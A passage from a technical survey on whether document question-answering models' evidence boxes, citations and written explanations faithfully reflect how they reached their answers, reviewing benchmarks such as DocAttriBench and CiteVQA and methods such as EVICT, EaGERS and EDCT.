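The answer 5,000 and the box around the credit limit are both wrong, but this box is probably the most faithful of the four because it shows where the largest-amount model got its number. Comparing a box with a reference therefore measures only whether the box is correct, and a correct box can be unfaithful. *Correctness is not faithfulness in retrieval augmented generation attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for systems that answer from retrieved texts. Yuan and colleagues cite it for the point that a source can support a statement even if the model did not rely on that source.

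### How DocAttriBench finds its reference boxes

The largest set of reference boxes comes from De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*. It has 295,554 question-answer pairs on 237,418 page images, taken from existing datasets of reports, scientific papers, slides and web pages. Drawing so many boxes by hand would cost too much, so they used a removal test:

1. Keep only questions whose evidence is on a single page.
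2. Divide the page into layout elements, such as paragraphs, headings, tables and pictures, with the layout software Docling.
3. Let Qwen2.5-VL-7B turn short answers into full sentences.
4. Hide each element in turn and measure how much less probable the answer becomes.
5. Take the element with the largest effect as the evidence, unless the effect is too small or another element comes close.

The fourth step is a method called MAPPET. It uses perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer of *N* tokens,

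$$\rho(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, q)\right).$$

The score of an element *R* is the rise in log-perplexity when a mask covers it:

$$S(R) = \log \rho(x_{\setminus R}) - \log \rho(x) = \frac{\Delta(R)}{N}.$$

Here Δ(*R*) is the fall in the answer's log-probability in the graded removal test, and MAPPET is that fall divided by the number of tokens in the answer. A question stays in the dataset only if its top element scores at least 0.1 and leads the next one by at least 0.1. If hiding an element lowers the probability of a five-token answer from 0.96 to 0.55, the score is 0.56/5 = 0.11, just above the minimum score. The same fall for a ten-token answer gives 0.056, and the question is dropped. A long answer therefore needs a much larger total fall in log-probability to stay in the dataset.

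De Grandis and colleagues sampled 100 examples from each source and had three annotators mark the evidence. Depending on the model and the source, MAPPET's unfiltered choice matched an annotated box in 20 to 95 percent of cases. The filter made a large difference. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they used to build the dataset, agreement on the remaining DocVQA examples was 98.9 percent. The boxes were mostly good, but some of the original answers they belonged to contained something invented. When those examples counted as errors, agreement was 88.0 percent on DocVQA and 74.6 percent on LongDocURL.

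De Grandis and colleagues also ran removal and keep-only tests on 1,600 examples. The table shows the average change in log-probability per token:

| Visible part of the page | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence | +0.061 | +0.107 |
| Everything except the evidence | −0.914 | −0.714 |
| Everything except a random region of the same size | −0.232 | −0.178 |

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are partly circular, because the filter had already removed examples where masking the evidence made little difference to that model. InternVL2.5-8B is a fairer test. Hiding the evidence roughly halved its average probability per token (*e*^−0.714 = 0.49), while a random mask reduced it to 84 percent of its original value. De Grandis and colleagues conclude that the regions are both sufficient and necessary. The small gains when only the evidence is visible are weaker support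 than they seem, because a model that returns whichever amount is left visible would also gain.

Like other removal tests that hide the value, MAPPET can't show whether the label mattered. The reference box would be the same if either invented model replaced Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The elements can also be coarse. If the layout software treats the three lines of the invoice as one table, the reference box contains every label and amount, and a model that answers 1,200 can still have a perfect box. Tables are the evidence for about 11 percent of the test boxes.

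### Sixteen models on DocAttriBench

De Grandis and colleagues tested fifteen general models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and VISA-7B, which had special training in drawing evidence boxes. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the reference is more than 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. The box score is the F1 of these matches. These are results for the questions taken from DocVQA:

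| Model | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.7 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.9 | 41.8 | 29.3 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 64.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| VISA-7B | 60.5 | 43.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on DocAttriBench | 61.9 | 75.3 | 44.1 |

General models also had low box scores on the other sources. The five models with more than 30 billion parameters were each scored on seven test sets, and only four of those 35 scores were above 35 percent, all from Qwen3-VL-32B. Most models with 2 or 3 billion parameters scored below 10 percent on most test sets.

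InternVL2.5-38B seems to be bad at drawing evidence boxes in general, so a wrong box reveals little about how it found an answer. In another task, where the models were given the reference answer and only had to draw the box, it still scored just 11.4 on DocVQA. Its score is therefore not good evidence that it guesses 64 percent of its answers correctly. A tight box can also fail, since the IoU may be around 0.3 if a model boxes only "1,440" and the reference covers the whole line.

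Drawing a box for a supplied answer is also useful because the answer comes from the dataset, so the box cannot record how the model reached it. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 46.8 over the seven test sets in this task, compared with 40.4 when it wrote its own answer with the box and 44.2 when it was given only the question and asked for a box without an answer. The model can evidently locate evidence for an answer it did not produce.

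Training also changes the boxes and the answers separately. De Grandis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on their data, which raised its average box score from 14.9 to 65.6, while its average answer accuracy fell from 59.6 to 58.5. If the boxes had shown how the model finds its answers, we might expect such a large gain in box score to affect accuracy more. Some of the gain may only come from the model learning the box size used in the benchmark. Either way, a good box score after this kind of training is poor evidence that the model now reads labels.

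### CiteVQA and long documents

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on longer documents. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages each. A model has to give the document, page and box for each part of its answer.

Ma and colleagues built the questions automatically. Language-model agents collected related passages, and a model wrote a question and an answer from them using templates based on real questions. To be kept, a question had to be answerable by another model from the collected evidence alone, but not by Qwen3-VL-235B without any document. Ma and colleagues then hid one piece of evidence at a time and called it crucial if a strong model could no longer answer. They also dropped questions with no crucial piece, which would happen if two pieces stated the same fact.

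The main score is strict attributed accuracy (SAA). Let *A* be the rating that a judge model gives the answer and *V* its rating of how well the cited regions support it, both from 0 to 5. Let *C* be the share of crucial pieces that a cited box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. Then

$$\text{SAA} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A \ge 4 \text{ and } (V \ge 4 \text{ or } C \ge 0.6) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

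The condition on *V* lets a model cite a valid passage that the benchmark didn't mark. These are six of the twenty models:

| Model | Answer rating, out of 100 | Crucial evidence found (%) | SAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
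| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

Qwen3.6-Plus answers about as well as Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, but its SAA is less than a quarter as high. A user couldn't tell from the quality of a model's answers whether to trust its citations. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may cite better.

The answer rating is an average that includes partly correct answers, so subtracting the SAA from it doesn't give the share of right answers with wrong citations. The SAA also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 found 31.0 percent of the crucial evidence on average, so at most 31.0/0.6, or 52 percent, of its answers can have passed on the basis of *C*. Its SAA is 59.0, so the rest must have passed because the judge found the cited regions convincing, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

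Ma and colleagues use the term "attribution hallucination" for a right answer with a citation to the wrong region. To check that they weren't just penalising imprecise boxes, they sorted all failures by cause. Citations to the wrong page or element made up 35 to 52 percent of failures, and badly drawn edges only 1 to 5 percent. Nearly all the others were wrong answers. Imprecise edges therefore explain few of these failures, though they might explain the low scores on DocAttriBench.

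The reason the models cite the wrong place is less clear. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but the regions it cited were blank or cut off. It can't have read the answer in a blank region. It may have read the right passage but failed to convert the position into coordinates, or it may have kept no usable record of the position. It may also have used a shortcut. We can't tell from the box which of these happened.

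Ma and colleagues also found that answers tend to be better when the cited evidence is better, and suggest that locating evidence may help a model answer. To test this, they gave four models only the pages with the evidence, which raised answer ratings by 2.0 to 5.3 points. For questions with several documents, giving the models only the right document raised ratings by 5.0 to 13.4 points. These gains are good evidence that long inputs make the task harder. However, a model that simply returns the largest amount would also improve, because fewer pages contain fewer competing amounts.

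### When a model cites a copy

Comparing citations with a single reference also penalises models for citing another copy of the same fact. Yuan and colleagues measured this on MMDocRAG, where models cite the passages and images they used. They rescored the published output of 91 systems on 200 questions. They found that 11.4 percent of the citations the benchmark had counted as false were strict copies of a required fact. The systems had also cited copies of the facts in 29.3 percent of the reference passages that the benchmark had counted as missed.

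If an invoice shows the same amount as "Total 1,440" and "Amount due 1,440", but only the first is the reference evidence, a system that cites both has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Yuan and colleagues give a real example with the same score, in which GPT-4.1 cited a table and a sentence that repeated the table's figures. If the copy also counts as correct, GPT-4.1's F1 is 1.

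Allowing for copies raised the average F1 from 0.533 to 0.601. GPT-4.1 remained first, but 11.4 percent of pairs among the 65 better systems changed order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th. The original score favours systems that cite many sources, since they are more likely to include every reference passage. The systems that fell furthest cited about five sources per question, compared with two or fewer for the fine-tuned systems.

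Software can't easily correct for this by searching for matching text, because at least 63 percent of the valid citations were in a different form from the reference, such as a sentence that repeats a value from a chart. Of two small vision-language models used as judges, one missed 13 of 49 such copies and the other missed 24.

Copies may also affect which questions DocAttriBench keeps. Its filter removes questions for which no single element stands out, and De Grandis and colleagues give repeated information as one reason for the filter. Yuan and colleagues checked 145 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, one of the benchmark's sources. DocAttriBench had kept 68 percent of those without a copy elsewhere in the document, but only 37 percent of those with one. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern for every type of evidence, but they can't be sure that the filter caused the difference because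 they didn't have its records.

Yuan and colleagues could compare 45 of the remaining boxes with their own annotation, and 40 of those covered the right evidence. But a model's score on DocAttriBench is weak evidence of how well it performs on financial reports or other documents that repeat their figures, because the benchmark under-represents questions about them.

### Masking the region a model cites

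A user who has no reference box can still test the box that the model gives. Kotte's *EVICT* (2026), a workshop paper, uses such a test to decide whether to trust an answer. According to Yuan and colleagues, the method removes the region that the model cites and withholds the answer if the removal doesn't change it.

EVICT compares the words in the two answers. If *s* is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in either, the score is

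$$\text{CED} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } s < 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{if } s \ge 0.7, \end{cases}$$

and the system abstains when the score is 0. On the example invoice, both invented models switch to a different number when the mask covers "Total 1,440", so both pass with a score of 1. Like any removal test on the value, EVICT can catch an answer from memory, but not a shortcut that uses the visible value.

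The word comparison can also mislead when answers are long. "The total amount due is 1,440" and "The total amount due is 1,200" share five of their seven distinct words, so *s* is 0.71 and the score is 0. The system would still abstain, even though the amount, the only word that matters, has changed.

Duplicated evidence causes a more serious failure. If the fact is still visible elsewhere, the answer stays the same after masking, and EVICT withholds it even though it is correct. Kotte acknowledges that such duplicates "will spuriously signal evidence-independence". He also advises against using the test for questions about charts, where most answers that stayed the same after masking were correct.

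In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, 86 percent of the correct answers about facts with a copy stayed correct after the first mask. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the annotated evidence, the test would reject all the answers that stayed correct.

The model's boxes were a bigger problem in practice. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model to point to its evidence, only 99 of 154 replies contained a usable box, and only 18 percent of those boxes overlapped any place that stated the fact. Masking the cited box left 18 of 26 correct answers unchanged even when the fact appeared only once, presumably because most masks covered something irrelevant. With boxes this inaccurate, EVICT mainly tests whether the model can point to its evidence. Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusion about deployed systems, whose boxes may be much better.

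### From a written rationale to a masked page

Instead of testing a citation after the answer, one can make the model answer again from the evidence it has described. Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering*, do this with a method called EaGERS, which needs no training:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, describes in words how to find the answer on the page.
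2. The system divides the page into a grid of 25 or 50 cells.
3. Three other models, BLIP, CLIP and ALIGN, turn the description and each cell into vectors and measure how similar they are.
4. Each of the three selects the most similar 30 percent of cells, and a majority vote determines the final selection.
5. The system blacks out the other cells, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers the question from what remains.

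In the last step the model doesn't receive its own description, which can affect the answer only through the choice of cells. The results are for the DocVQA validation set:

| System | Exact match (%) | ANLS (0–100) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whole page | 71.17 | 82.90 | 7.21 |
| EaGERS, 25 cells | 64.20 | 75.25 | 16.98 |
| EaGERS, 50 cells | 66.67 | 77.94 | 17.49 |
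| EaGERS, 25 cells with a 15% margin | 72.72 | 82.52 | 16.72 |
| EaGERS, 50 cells with a 15% margin | 74.50 | 83.31 | 17.48 |

The best version scores 3.3 points higher on exact match than the model alone, but ANLS barely changes and the running time more than doubles. Hormazábal and colleagues conclude that the model has become explainable without losing performance, and that it perhaps reads better when given less input.

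A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Suppose the selected cells from the invoice with the credit limit of 5,000 include the three lines at the bottom but not the credit limit. The largest-amount model now answers 1,440 instead of 5,000, and the probability of the right answer rises from less than 0.02 to 0.96. The model still ignores the labels, and its shortcut works only because the mask hides the credit limit.

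The effect of the margin supports the same conclusion. Adding a margin to the 50 cells raised exact matches by 7.8 points, more than twice the gain over the model alone. Hormazábal and colleagues suggest that without a margin, the grid sometimes cuts through the relevant text. If so, accuracy here depends heavily on whether the answer is legible, and it does not show whether the description was true.

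Masking ensures that the second answer uses only the selected cells. But three outside models selected those cells, and the description came before both the mask and the answer, so it can't be a report of how the model read the masked page. It also doesn't explain the answer the model would have given from the whole page, unless the model is shown to find both answers in the same way.

As with DocVXQA's masks, two useful controls would be to compare the selected cells with random ones and to swap the labels inside the selection. A third would be to select cells using the description for a different question about the same page. Hormazábal and colleagues report none of these controls. They say the descriptions sometimes refer to irrelevant areas, but leave measuring how often to later work.

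### Testing the written explanation itself

A written explanation can also serve as a prediction about what will happen when the input changes. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) tests explanations this way for questions about photographs. Its method, EDCT, obtains the model's answer and explanation, uses a generative model to edit the visual details that the explanation mentions, and asks the question again. If a model says that a street is wet because people are carrying umbrellas, for example, the method could remove the umbrellas. A consistency score then summarises whether the model's responses fit its explanation.

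Written explanations are promising for documents because a sentence can state a relation that a box or heatmap can't. A model might explain, "I found the word Total and read the amount next to it." Swapping the labels tests this explanation, which is probably false if the answer stays at 1,440. A model might also write, "I chose the largest amount on the page." That explanation would be faithful for the largest-amount model, and adding a credit limit of 5,000 would confirm it by changing the answer to 5,000.

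EDCT would need some changes to work on documents. A generative fill might write a new number on an invoice, so it would be safer to use ordinary software to replace the exact text. The choice of edit also matters, because EDCT counts an explanation as faithful only if the details it cites were necessary for the answer. If we delete "Total", a model that had used the label might still work out 1,440 from the subtotal and the tax, and its true explanation would fail the test.

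An explanation can also pass a test while omitting a cue that the model uses. The model described earlier gives an amount 4 points for being the largest and 8 for having the right label. Its explanation is that it reads the label, and its answer follows the label when we swap "Total" and "Subtotal". But when the question is about a discount that isn't on the invoice, it outputs 1,440 with a probability of 0.96, because the size of the amount is then the only cue left. Size isn't in the explanation, so someone designing a test from the explanation alone would have no reason to include that question.
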